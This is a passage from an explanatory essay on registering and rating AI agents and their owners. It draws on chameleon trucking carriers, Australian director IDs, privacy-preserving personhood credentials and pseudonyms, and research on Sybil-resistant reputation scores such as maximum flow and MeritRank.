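US regulators face the same difficulty with trucking and bus companies. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gives each company a number and files its crashes, inspections and fines under that number. A *chameleon carrier* sheds its record by registering again as a new company. In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. According to *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, the operator was a chameleon carrier whose earlier company FMCSA had ordered off the road two months before the crash. At the time, an owner could apply online with the same name, address and phone number as before, and the agency had no process for detecting the match.

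After the crash, FMCSA began vetting new bus companies, and later household movers, but these two groups made up only 2 per cent of new applicants in 2010. GAO tested a way to screen all new applicants by comparing each one's registration with those of all earlier carriers and giving points for exact matches.

| Matching detail | Points |
|---|---|
| Company name and officer's name, if both match | 1 |
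| Social security number | 2 |
| Employer tax number | 2 |
| Dun & Bradstreet number, a commercial business identifier | 2 |
| Phone number | 1 |
| Address | 0.5 |

Matching addresses added little to the score because they produced about 10 million matching pairs, while social security numbers produced 201. A newcomer with an old carrier's company name, officer and phone number scored 2, above GAO's threshold of 1.5. GAO flagged the newcomer only if the old carrier also had a motive to hide, such as a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating, or bankruptcy.

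The method flagged 759 newcomers in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Over the six years it flagged 5,640, or 1.7 per cent of all applicants. By the end of 2010, 18 per cent of the flagged carriers had been in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Crashes involving flagged carriers killed 217 people.

GAO didn't investigate how many of these carriers were chameleons, but its figures allow a rough estimate. In 2010, 0.28 per cent of old carriers without a recorded motive matched a newcomer at this threshold, compared with 0.61 per cent of those with one. Many of the matches in the first group were probably innocent, since owners may also register a new company after a divorce, a death or a move. If all of them were innocent, and innocent matches were equally common in both groups, they would make up nearly half of the matches in the second group. The true share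 could be higher, because troubled firms may have more innocent reasons to reorganise, or lower, because some chameleons had no recorded motive.

Refusing every flagged applicant would have kept out 996 carriers that later had a severe crash, along with 4,644 that had none by the end of 2010. GAO sensibly proposed using the score to decide which applicants to investigate. It estimated that adding two or three specialists to the existing six would be enough to vet the flagged freight companies too, although FMCSA thought it would need more than that.

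Of 3,002 household movers that FMCSA vetted, 527 switched to applying as freight carriers, which it didn't vet. Officials suspected that some switched to avoid scrutiny but couldn't be certain. A marketplace that vetted only bookkeeping agents might likewise find some of them returning as data-entry agents.

Proving that two companies were the same was harder than spotting a match. Florida required proof that the same people were involved in both, so an owner could get around the rule by naming a spouse or other relative as the new company's officer. New York required proof that the old company had closed before the new one opened, so an owner who ran both at once was harder to pursue. A rule like New York's would be useless for agents whose principal keeps spare keys active.

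The penalties were also weak. A first fine for evading the rules was $200 to $500, while applying for permission to operate cost $300. But officials worried that much higher fines would encourage more owners to become chameleons to avoid paying. Likewise, a heavier penalty on an agent's key gives its owner more reason to abandon the key, unless the penalty follows the owner.

FMCSA began testing GAO's formula in 2013 and extended its vetting to all new applicants in 2016, according to GAO. This didn't end the problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation complained in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) that a fraudster had needed only an email address, a name and a physical address to register. GAO's formula compares details that applicants supply themselves, so it can catch an owner who reuses a phone number but not one who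 buys a new phone and invents a new company name.

The department's new system, Motus, opened in May 2026 and requires government identity documents, face scans and outside checks on the business. It is too early to tell how well it works. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reports that by September, FMCSA had paused enforcement of the updates that carriers must file every two years while it stabilised the system, and was warning about fake websites imitating it. FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026) describes a bill that would let the transportation secretary deactivate certain carriers' numbers immediately.

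A register also loses track of owners after they sign up. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Unveils Motus to Modernize Carrier Registration* reports that FMCSA recently sent letters to 2.2 million registered users, and 18 per cent were undeliverable. Fraud may explain some of these, and business closures may explain others.

### Phoenix companies and director IDs

Australia has a similar problem across many industries. In illegal phoenix activity, directors abandon a company to avoid paying its debts, then carry on the same business through a new one. Workers, suppliers and the tax office may go unpaid, while the new company starts with a clean record.

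Australia introduced director IDs in November 2021. Directors must apply for themselves and prove their identity. Each gets one 15-digit number, which they keep for life even if they change their name, join another company or move abroad. Investigators can use it to connect a director to a series of failed companies with different names and addresses. It also helps them tell apart two directors with the same name, so that one isn't blamed for what the other did.

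A separate 2020 law restricted the backdating of resignations, which directors could use to appear to have left before the misconduct. An agent register would likewise need reliable dates for changes in who controls a principal.

The trucking and phoenix cases both suggest binding an agent's record to the people who control its principal, because a company is too easy to replace. A Legal Entity Identifier could lead a client to a company the thief set up last week, but a link to the thief's own director ID would also lead to the earlier company. The link should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic ban, since honest directors also have companies that fail.

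### Stand-ins, foreign owners and large fleets

Director IDs and face scans identify the person who registers, who may be a stand-in for the real owner. This is a bigger problem with agents than with trucks, because an agent has no vehicle or shop counter to inspect. Roadside inspectors have caught chameleons by noticing an old company's name under fresh paint. In a 2009 investigation, GAO described a new Californian bus company that had its banned predecessor's brochures and business cards on the counter. With an agent, a stand-in could register it, hand over the key, and have nothing more to do with it.

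Foreign principals are also harder to reach. A truck has to use American roads, where an inspector can stop it whoever owns it, but an agent's principal may live in a country where the marketplace can't verify documents or collect a fine. Refusing every agent whose principal lives there would exclude many honest newcomers.

A platform with many agents has less work to do if it checks their owners instead. FMCSA's specialists each vetted about 350 companies a year. At that rate, one specialist would need about 4,300 years to check Moltbook's 1.5 million agents individually, but about 49 years to check their 17,000 owners. Automated checks would be much faster, but checking every agent would still take roughly 90 times as long as checking every owner.

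FMCSA also worried that screening would miss owners who changed identity before anyone had recorded a violation. An owner who steals from a client can replace an agent's key within minutes, long before the client complains. If the platform has already linked both keys to the same person, it can still apply a late complaint about the old key to the new one.

Using a stand-in to register remains the main way to avoid being traced. If a register allows each person only one record, a stand-in whose record includes a theft is of little further use, and the thief has to find another. A new identity then costs whatever the next stand-in charges. Like any fixed cost, this will deter small thefts but not large ones.

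## One pseudonym per person, without a name

A register that traces every agent to its owner also makes it easier to profile that owner. Suppose a woman's assistant uses one DID for everything. In one week it asks a fertility clinic about prices, gets quotes from two divorce lawyers, and orders a book on personal bankruptcy. Each business sees only one errand, but anyone who can compare their logs, such as a data broker, can use the DID to link the errands and get her name from the book's delivery address. If the businesses also rate their customers' agents in a public register, the broker can link the errands without the logs.

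Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agents can reveal more than web browsing does, because they pass on their users' goals and constraints. Browsing records might show that somebody looked at flights, while an agent's request might show that the traveller has a medical condition, has a limited budget, and is going to a job interview without their employer's knowledge.

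The woman could give her assistant a new key for every errand, but then the assistant could never build a record. A compromise is to give her one pseudonym per setting, different in each. *BISON* (2024), a design for logging in to online services, aims to give each user a single fixed pseudonym at each service that nobody can link to the user's pseudonyms elsewhere. If users could use any number of pseudonyms at one service, the login system would no longer protect that service against Sybil attacks.

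### Once-in-a-lifetime identifiers

In Friedman and Resnick's version, an intermediary issues each person one special identifier per arena. Ordinary identifiers remain free, but everybody defects against anyone who uses an ordinary one. Holders of special identifiers can go back to punishing only the offender among them, for a single period.

This restores nearly full cooperation in their model because a player who cheats does better by keeping its identifier than by switching. If a tenth of the players leave each period, a player who has just cheated can expect to earn another 7.2 units if it keeps its identifier and accepts the punishment, but nothing if it switches to an ordinary identifier, because everybody then defects against it.

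Newcomers with special identifiers don't have to accept worse treatment at first, since nobody can mistake them for returning cheats. The average payoff therefore rises from about 0.947 to almost 1, and mistakes account for the small remaining loss. Unlike an entry fee, the scheme also works for both rich and poor players, because cheats lose cooperation rather than money.

The intermediary has to know who is asking so that it can refuse a second request from the same person. A *blind signature* keeps it from learning which pseudonym the person receives. Friedman and Resnick explain the technique with an envelope and carbon paper.

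1. Alice types her new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The intermediary checks her signature and makes sure that she hasn't already had an identifier for this arena.
3. It signs the outside of the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
4. Alice opens the envelope and shows the letter to other players, who recognise the intermediary's signature.

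In software, the pseudonym is a public key, and Alice "seals" it by multiplying it by a random number. For example, suppose the intermediary uses the RSA signature method, publishes the numbers 33 and 3, and keeps 7 secret. (Real keys have hundreds of digits.) To sign a number, the intermediary raises it to the 7th power and divides by 33, and the remainder is the signature. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, dividing by 33 and seeing whether the remainder is the original number.

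1. Alice's pseudonym is 5, and her random number is 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. She sends the 7.
2. The intermediary signs it. The 7th power of 7 is 823,543, which leaves 28.
3. Alice divides 28 by her random number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on her pseudonym.
4. Another player cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is genuine.

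The intermediary saw 7 and 28, but never 5 or 14. It would have received the same 7 if Alice's pseudonym had been 26 and her random number 32, so it can't work out which pseudonym it signed.

The intermediary may still be able to guess which pseudonym belongs to whom. If Alice is the only person to request an identifier on Tuesday, and one new pseudonym appears on Wednesday, it is probably hers. Friedman and Resnick suggest waiting for a random length of time before using a new identifier, although in a small market with few newcomers the wait might have to be long. An intermediary that serves several arenas also has to know which one each request is for, so it would learn that Alice had joined a support group for alcoholics, though not what she wrote there.

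### From yearly parties to personhood credentials

*An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (Ford and Strauss, 2008) compares the problem to a masquerade ball. The organisers can throw out a misbehaving guest without removing the guest's mask, but they must also refuse latecomers, or the guest can change costumes and walk back in. Ford and Strauss want online identities to work the same way, and call such identities *accountable pseudonyms*.

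Pseudonym parties rely on attendance in person, because someone can have several passports, phones and bank cards, or none, but only one body. On the same day each year, local groups would hold parties and give everyone who came a certificate and a hand stamp that took a few days to wear off. People would use the certificate to log in to a server, which would open at most one account per certificate on each participating website. Nobody would have to give a name, but the server would hold the links between certificates and accounts, so users would have to trust its operators to keep them secret. Ford and Strauss expected costs similar to those of elections, which were typically $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries.

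A website could ban an abuser until the next party. This is a weak penalty for a thief who can choose when to steal, because they can steal the day before the party and have a new certificate the day after. Ford (2015), in *Let's verify real people, not real names*, argues that abusers get most of their power from having many pseudonyms rather than one. That is true of ballot stuffing and fake reviews, but the thief on job 201 needed only one key.

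*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing anything else about them. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder uses it to create a separate pseudonym at each service. The issuer can't trace these pseudonyms, even by sharing data with the services. Governments or other trusted institutions could issue the credentials, which would expire or require regular checks so that stolen ones would eventually stop working.

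Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. Each person could then get only one credential from each issuer, but a marketplace that accepted credentials from three issuers would give a cheat three chances instead of one.

The credential has to belong to the principal, since an agent has no body by which to count it. Adler and colleagues describe a hypothetical marketplace where each AI assistant proves that a real person stands behind it. If that person doesn't deal with harm their assistant causes, the marketplace can temporarily stop them from vouching for any assistant.

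An early product of this kind already exists. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that World, a crypto project that verifies people by scanning their irises, has released a test version of software that lets them give agents proof of this verification. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer gives the example of a ticket site that could limit how many tickets each person buys, however many agents they send.

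*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes giving each person a limited number of anonymous tokens, which they or their agents spend to enter websites. A site can tell that each visit comes from a person or their agent, but it can't recognise the same visitor the next time. This is enough to limit how often one person can appear, but reputation also requires a lasting pseudonym that the site can attach reviews to.

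### Many agents from one credential

A principal with several agents needs several identifiers, but their number has to stay within a limit. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) shows how to derive them all from one secret number, called a seed. The method uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the bookkeeping agent's principal, with a limit of five identifiers, it would work as follows.

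1. The issuer checks the principal's identity and signs a credential that contains the seed in sealed form. It never sees the seed, but it makes sure that each person uses only one.
2. The principal's phone feeds three things into a scrambling function: the seed, the name of the setting ("bookkeeping") and a number from 1 to 5. The output is a pseudonym. The same inputs always produce the same pseudonym, but without the seed nobody can tell that two pseudonyms are related.
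3. The phone sends the marketplace the pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the principal has a valid credential, that the pseudonym comes from its seed, and that the number is between 1 and 5. It doesn't reveal which number.
4. The principal uses the pseudonym to sign a delegation to one agent's key.

A sixth agent would need the number 6, and the proof would fail. If the principal reused the number 3, the phone would produce the same third pseudonym as before, and the marketplace would find the record attached to it. The issuer takes part only in the first step, so unlike Friedman and Resnick's intermediary, it doesn't learn which settings the principal has joined.

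The limit also depends on the issuers. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that someone with several seeds could create several times as many pseudonyms. If the marketplace accepted three issuers and the principal got a seed from each, the principal could have 15 bookkeeping agents that looked unrelated.

If the marketplace bans one of the five pseudonyms, the other four remain usable, because nobody can link them to the banned one. The principal could therefore commit five thefts before running out of pseudonyms. Two other arrangements would let a ban extend beyond a single pseudonym.

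| Arrangement | What clients can see | What a ban reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Five unlinked pseudonyms | Agents that look unrelated | One agent |
| One pseudonym for the principal, with any number of agents under it | Which agents have the same principal | All the principal's agents in that setting |
| Unlinked pseudonyms with anonymous blocking | Agents that look unrelated | All the principal's agents in that setting, when they next have to prove they aren't blocked |

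Reid and colleagues favour giving each human principal one root credential and letting others see which agents belong to the same principal. This is usually the best arrangement for reputation. Clients can pool the ratings of all the principal's agents, and the agents can't pose as independent customers to give one another good ratings. The arrangement also doesn't need a limit on the number of agents per principal. A limit of five would have excluded the average owner on Moltbook, who had 88 agents.

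With *anonymous blocking*, a service can shut out a person without learning who they are or which other pseudonyms they use. In one common design, every transaction leaves a tag that only the user's credential could have produced. If the transaction turns out to be fraudulent, the service adds the tag to a public blocklist. Anyone who wants to keep using the service must then prove, in zero knowledge, that their credential produced none of the listed tags, which the fraudster can't do under any pseudonym.

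*Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) describes a blocking system built into the messaging services Signal and Slack. Members can post under as many unlinkable personas as they like, but a member who breaks the rules loses the ability to post anonymously. The system does the slow calculations in advance, so it is fast enough for live chat. However, a persona that lasts for one conversation never builds up a record, so anonymous blocking can deter misconduct but doesn't help clients identify which of the unblocked agents are good.

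A mistaken ban does more damage when it reaches all of a principal's agents, and Adler and colleagues warn that strict enforcement could also shut out people who broke a rule by accident. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a single period of punishment is enough, which gives some reason for leniency. A marketplace where one theft can bring in far more than an ordinary job would need longer bans, but not necessarily permanent ones.

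Even a permanent ban doesn't get a client's money back. Adler and colleagues note that a victim must be able to identify the principal to sue, which a personhood credential alone doesn't allow. Agents that handle large sums under a pseudonym would still need a stake or escrow.

### Who certifies that a person is unique

Governments already keep records that are meant to list each person once. EU countries must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, and the identity data in it must be unique within each country. Porcelli bases the Clear Human Web on these wallets.

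Wallets can't yet limit each person to one pseudonym. Under the current design, a user can have several pseudonyms at one service, delete one and get another. A phone can also hold more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms. The European Commission's working papers say that a limit will be necessary in the long run. Until the design supports one, a principal who has committed theft could discard a wallet pseudonym and get a new one, much as they could with an ordinary key.

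A state that issues credentials can also revoke them. In Porcelli's design, someone whose identity data the state has revoked can't get new tokens, but their existing ones work until they expire. The state could also try to keep a way to unmask people. Netzpolitik.org's *EUDI wallet: A wallet full of loopholes* quoted a critic who said the draft rules for the wallet's pseudonyms contained a backdoor that let law enforcement trace every pseudonym to a real person. The Commission took the draft offline for further work. In Mayrhofer and colleagues' proposed scheme, the issuer couldn't trace anyone because it never learns the seed.

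Privacy makes a dishonest issuer harder to catch. If an issuer sold 1,000 credentials for people who don't exist, each would produce valid proofs, and nobody could look up the person behind it. Ford and Strauss worried that party organisers might print more certificates than there were guests. An auditor could compare the number of certificates with the number of guests, or check an issuer's enrolment files, but couldn't find the fakes by studying pseudonyms. Friedman and Resnick would require regular audits. They would also auction the right to be the only intermediary in an arena, because competing intermediaries would have to share customer lists to keep each person to one identifier.

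### Rented, stolen and lost credentials

Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019, tried to give each person one account by having everyone take a test at the same time. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024) reports that the tests did verify humans, but that many of these people belonged to hidden pools, mostly run by "puppeteers". At best, the puppeteers paid people to keep passing the tests and hand over their secret keys. According to Porcelli, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 per cent of the accounts by May 2022.

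Renting a credential may be even easier with agents. The renter doesn't need the owner's seed or phone, because the owner can sign a delegation to the renter's agent, and it looks exactly like a delegation to the owner's own agent. Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people. Tasks there such as credential fraud and getting around authentication paid a median of $25. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that limits per person hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials.

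Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend their true identity. A pseudonym for a single setting is much easier to lend. In a country with 10 million adults and 10,000 bookkeepers, 9.99 million people have a bookkeeping pseudonym they will never use. If one of them rents it out and the renter gets it banned, the owner loses nothing they wanted. The owner would lose more if the ban also applied to the places where they shop or work. Porcelli mentions a possible deterrent, a token that lets the buyer steal the seller's secret. It isn't part of any standard and would need changes to wallets.

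Theft is worse for the owner, who may find out only when a service bans them for something the thief did. The issuer could cancel the stolen credential and provide a new one, but if it replaced the seed too, a cheat could claim to have lost a phone and start again with a clean record. Adler and colleagues recognise that making credentials easier to replace reduces the value of a stolen one but makes it harder to limit each person to one.

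Restoring the old seed avoids the conflict, because it reproduces all the old pseudonyms, including any banned ones. Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend storing the seed in the encrypted backups that phones already make. These generally work only between phones of the same type, so someone switching from an iPhone to an Android phone would still need the old phone to transfer the seed. Each copy also adds risk, because anyone who gets the seed, perhaps by forcing the owner to export it, can work out all the owner's pseudonyms and link everything done under them.

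Some people will lose both the phone and the backup. If players in Friedman and Resnick's game had a 1 per cent chance of losing their identifier each period, about one in twelve would lose it before leaving the market. When anyone can get a new name at will, these players pay dues again. With a once-in-a-lifetime identifier and no replacement, they could never return to the market. An issuer could offer a new seed after a long wait, such as a year. The wait would be hard on honest people, but it would also slow whitewashing.

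### People without documents, and companies

Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identity document. The EU wallet also excludes residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable phone. If other players followed Friedman and Resnick's strategy and defected against every ordinary identifier, these people would be worse off than newcomers are today. Friedman and Resnick assume that everyone can get a special identifier, so refusing one shows that a player is untrustworthy. When some people can't get one, players who follow the strategy would also punish people who merely lack a passport.

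Making the credential voluntary doesn't solve this, because Adler and colleagues expect that as trustworthy principals verify their agents, people will become suspicious of unverified ones. A marketplace could instead let principals without a credential join by paying dues or posting a stake. Cheats could join this way too, but they would face the same costs as they do now. Ford's pseudonym parties would include more people, since guests need no documents and could even wear masks, but someone has to hold a party near them.

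A rule of one pseudonym per person doesn't fit organisations. If a firm with 500 employees used their personal credentials, it could have 500 pseudonyms, and an employee who left could take an agent's record along. A ban for the firm's misconduct would also fall on whichever employee had signed the delegation. Giving each company its own credential doesn't solve the phoenix problem unless the issuer also ties the credential to the people who control the company. Most companies already trade under a public name, so named registration is probably simpler for them, and pseudonyms are more useful to individuals.

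### How wide a setting should be

Friedman and Resnick ask whether one identifier should cover only eBay's auctions of Beanie Babies (small stuffed toys), all eBay auctions, or auctions on every site. An identifier that covers more auctions gives buyers more history to judge a seller by, and a bad record affects the seller in more places. But someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys may not want customers to connect the two.

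Suppose the bookkeeping agent works on five marketplaces. On each, it can either work honestly for an expected $3,000 in future profit or steal $5,000. If every marketplace is a separate setting, stealing brings in $2,000 more than honest work on each, and the principal can repeat the theft on one after another. If all five are one setting, the first theft brings in $5,000 but costs $15,000 in future profit, so honesty is the better choice.

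The principal could still steal from all five on the same afternoon, before the first complaint could warn the other marketplaces. This would bring in $25,000 for the same loss of $15,000. A human bookkeeper would struggle to win and betray that many clients at once, but copies of an agent could do it easily. A wide setting therefore works best with a limit on the total amount a principal's agents can hold for clients across all marketplaces.

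The technology makes narrow settings the default. Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend using a website's own address as the name of the setting, and want to prevent one site from requesting another site's pseudonym. This stops a clinic and a shop from secretly using the same name to compare customers, but it also stops five marketplaces from sharing a ban list unless wallets allow groups of sites to use a common name. Such wallets would need to tell users which sites were in the group before they joined.

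Separate pseudonyms protect the woman with the assistant only if nothing else links her errands. Adler and colleagues warn that websites can still track people through their browsers, and Porcelli warns that network addresses can connect visits. Using the same bank card or delivery address would also link the errands. If the assistant mentioned the divorce when ordering the book, it would reveal what the pseudonyms were supposed to hide.

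Pseudonyms can also change over time. If the setting's name includes the year, everyone gets a new pseudonym each January, and nobody can link one year's errands to the next. But this also erases good records, and a cheat can escape a bad one by waiting until New Year. This may not matter much for a personal assistant that mostly pays in advance, because shops need little history to accept its money. It would be a poor fit for the bookkeeping agent, whose clients hand over their money first and need to know what it did last year.

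## Fake identities that vouch for each other

A rule of one pseudonym per person would stop a principal from posing as fifty satisfied customers, but agent registers that anyone can join have no such rule, so they have to compute scores from reports that may all come from the same party. If a register simply averaged its reviews, a thief could give his new bookkeeping agent a perfect score by inventing fifty of them.

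Weighting each review by the reviewer's own score makes praise from a respected agent count for more than praise from an unknown one, but attackers can still exploit it by creating fake identities. In a common method, every identity starts with equal standing and passes it to the identities it vouches for, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in roughly this way, treating a link as a vote. If an attacker adds 9,000 fake identities to a network of 1,000 honest ones, the fakes start with 90 per cent of the total standing and can pass it to whichever agent the attacker wants to promote.

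### Why counting identities fails

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that strangers on a network can't reliably prove they are different parties unless a central authority vouches for them. Without an authority, a participant can either test newcomers directly or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

A direct test might be a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute. Someone with 100 times the computing power can solve 100 puzzles in that minute and pass as 100 parties. The puzzles also have to go out to everyone at the same moment, because otherwise one ordinary computer can solve any number of them one after another, each under a different key.

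Relying on others to vouch for identities is no safer. If a network accepts any identity that three accepted identities vouch for, three colluders can bring in as many fakes as they like. A single attacker with four times the resources of the weakest honest participant can do the same, because it can first get three identities through the puzzles and then have them vouch for the rest.

Douceur concludes that these checks work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone runs them at the same time, and an identity needs more vouchers than there are attackers. These conditions are unrealistic for any large network, especially one where some agents run on laptops and others in data centres.

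The central authority may not be obvious. For example, a system that tells computers apart by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that assign those addresses. Passport checks, domain names and personhood credentials also rely on such authorities. A register without a central authority has to assume that fake identities will get in, and has to compute scores in a way that gives them little advantage.

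### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful symmetric score resists Sybil attacks, because an attacker can copy the entire network with fake identities. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of reports, so renaming the identities doesn't change it.

1. Suppose a register holds 1,000 identities. The best agent scores 95 and the thief's agent scores 20.
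2. The thief registers 1,000 new keys, one to match each existing identity.
3. Wherever one real identity has praised another, the thief has the matching fakes do the same.
4. The register now contains two identical networks. A symmetric formula must give the fake copy of the best agent the same score as the best agent itself, so the thief owns an identity that ties for first place.

This attack works against any symmetric formula except one that gives everybody the same score. It is also fairly practical when the register is public, because the attacker can download the original network and have software write the fake reviews. The theorem covers a fixed set of reports without dates. A real register could favour the older network, but that would penalise newcomers, and a patient attacker could wait for the copy to age.

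A client can break the symmetry because it knows which identity is its own. The thief can copy the client too, but the real client's past dealings all lead into the real network. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores computed along paths from the client resist Sybil attacks.

A platform could instead choose a few trusted identities and start every calculation from them, so that all its users see the same scores. EigenTrust, the peer-to-peer system mentioned earlier, relies on trusted members of this kind. But whoever chooses them acts as a central authority.

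### Trust that flows from the client

The best-known score of this kind uses *maximum flow*, a calculation of the most water a network of pipes can carry between two points. Here each pipe is one party's trust in another, and its capacity is the value of the good work the first party has received from the second. An agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the client requesting the score.

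Suppose a bakery has bought $100 of good work from a payroll agent and $60 from a tax agent. An honest bookkeeping agent has sold $40 of work to the payroll agent and $80 to the tax agent, but has never dealt with the bakery. The route through the payroll agent can carry $40. The route through the tax agent can carry only $60, because the bakery trusts the tax agent only up to that amount. The bookkeeping agent's score is the sum, $100.

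An attacker now adds fifty fake identities, each claiming to have received $1 million of excellent work from all the others. No honest party has ever dealt with any of them, so no route leads to them from the bakery and they all score zero. Then one fake does $30 of real work for the payroll agent.

| What the attacker does | Honest agent's score | Score of the fake that worked | Score of each other fake |
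|---|---|---|---|
| Has the fakes praise one another | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Has one fake do $30 of real work | $100 | $30 | $30 |
| Multiplies the fakes' praise by ten | $100 | $30 | $30 |

Every route from the bakery to the fakes now passes through the link between the payroll agent and the fake that worked. That link carries $30, so no fake can score more than $30, whatever the fakes claim about one another.

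This also makes whitewashing harder. Before the theft on job 201, the thief could have used the old bookkeeping key to praise the new one, and clients who trusted the old key would have trusted the new one too. But if they stop trusting the old key after the theft, the new key also loses its score. With plain averages, a complaint against the old key doesn't affect the new key's reviews.

However, maximum flow limits each fake's score but not their total. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that maximum flow meets Cheng and Friedman's standard, because no fake can outscore its creator, but that an attacker can still profit from the fakes' combined scores. If the bakery advances $30 to any agent that scores $30, the fifty fakes can take $1,500 between them in return for $30 of honest work. To limit the whole group to $30,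 the bakery has to reduce its remaining trust with each advance, leaving less for the other fakes.

### Getting more out than goes in

*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies networks whose members work for one another without pay, as in file sharing. An *accounting mechanism* tallies what each member has contributed and consumed, so that others can decide whom to help. Fake identities are more dangerous here than in web search. Someone who links fake sites to a real one wants only the real site to rank well, but in a work network each fake with a good score can ask for help. An agent marketplace where clients pay in advance is more like the work network, since every well-rated key can collect money.

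Seuken and Parkes proved that a mechanism is vulnerable to an extreme attack if it has four reasonable properties: identities with no dealings don't affect anyone's score, renaming identities changes nothing, nobody gains by misreporting, and one good report from a known partner can raise a stranger's score. A simplified version of the proof follows.

1. Bob has worked for Alice, so she gives some weight to his reports.
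2. Carol works for Bob, he reports it truthfully, and Alice becomes willing to work for Carol.
3. Bob invents a fake called Dave and files the same report about him.
4. Alice knows nothing else about either of them, so the rule about renaming means that she must treat Dave exactly as she would treat Carol. Bob gets her work through Dave.

In this proof, Seuken and Parkes treat the attack's return as unlimited because the attack itself takes no work. Stannat and colleagues object that Bob first had to earn Alice's trust. If he did ten hours of work for her and got one hour back through Dave, he has lost nine hours. His return is unlimited only if he can keep inventing new Daves using the trust he earned from the same ten hours.

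They repair the theorem by adding the condition that vouching for another fake doesn't lower the scores of the earlier ones. Many existing mechanisms meet this condition, including the maximum-flow score in the bakery example, and under it Bob's return is unlimited. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already reached a similar result while counting the attacker's early work against his gains. They showed that the attack can't be stopped if Alice will help everyone Bob recommends, however many there are, but that it can be if she is only sure to help one of them. For the second case, the paper gives a mechanism in which Bob's recommendations gradually use up her trust in him.

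Bob can still make a small profit, because he keeps his own standing while Dave gets some help. Seuken and Parkes show that lowering Bob's score whenever Alice helps somebody on his recommendation removes this profit, but it also gives an honest Bob a reason not to report Carol's good work. They prove that, under the same rules on disconnected and renamed identities, no mechanism can simultaneously encourage honest reports, give weight to recommendations, and prevent the attacker from profiting. For agents, allowing a small, bounded profit is probably the least harmful compromise, since a reputation system has little information to use without honest recommendations.

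The 2011 paper also offers a partial defence, which recalculates each score with every group of up to K identities left out and uses the lowest result. With K set at two, two fakes can't raise anyone's score. This may help where extra identities are hard to get, such as when each one needs its own internet address. It does little in a market where a principal can create thousands of keys in an afternoon.

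Stannat and colleagues prove that the extreme attack fails if a mechanism meets five conditions. The two most important are that all the fakes one attacker vouches for must together score no more than a single fake would, and that a chain of fakes, each vouching for the next, must have a finite total score however long it gets. The drawback is that honest agents also have to share trust. If the payroll agent recommends ten good bookkeepers, each may get only a tenth of the trust it deserves.

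### Limiting the attacker's gain

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) turns these conditions into a working method. It is designed to keep an attacker's total gain below a fixed multiple of what their honest work earned, no matter how many fake identities they add. It doesn't try to prevent Sybil attacks or identify the fakes.

Their most resistant versions use random walks. A walk starts at the client's own identity and moves to a party the client has praised, with higher praise making a party more likely to be chosen. From there it moves to someone that party has praised, and so on. An agent's score depends on how often the walks reach it.

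- Each party's praise counts only as a share of all the praise it gives, so an attacker who vouches for fifty fakes divides the same number of visits among them.
- At every step, the walk has a fixed chance of ending. If the chance is 40 per cent, 60 per cent of the walks that reach the attacker go on to a first fake, 36 per cent to a second, and 22 per cent to a third. An endless chain of fakes would together get at most 1.5 times as many visits as the attacker.
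- An agent loses part of its score if nearly all the walks that reach it pass through the same intermediary, because fakes often have only one link to the honest network.

The researchers tested the method on almost three years of posts and votes by 2,057 participants in the forum of MakerDAO, a blockchain organisation that its members govern. The simulated attacker was one of the ten most reputable members, chosen at random, and repeatedly added new fake identities. Ending walks early and penalising dependence on one intermediary both limited the attacker's gain, and worked best together.

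Giving old feedback less weight made the attack more profitable, because the attacker could add new fake identities every week, whose reports counted more than older ones. This conflicts with the advice for dealing with traitors, which was to keep only recent history. A register that faces both threats might count complaints immediately but delay counting new praise.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) offers a guarantee about losses instead of scores. Users repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another, and the protocol limits the damage that each malicious or incompetent user can do. The worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions and doesn't depend on the number of users. If the loss grew with the square root of the number of deals, for example, it would be 10 units after 100 deals and 100 units after 10,000, so the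 loss per deal would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. It is most valuable to agents that make thousands of small purchases, and a client that pays two large advances a year makes too few deals to benefit much.

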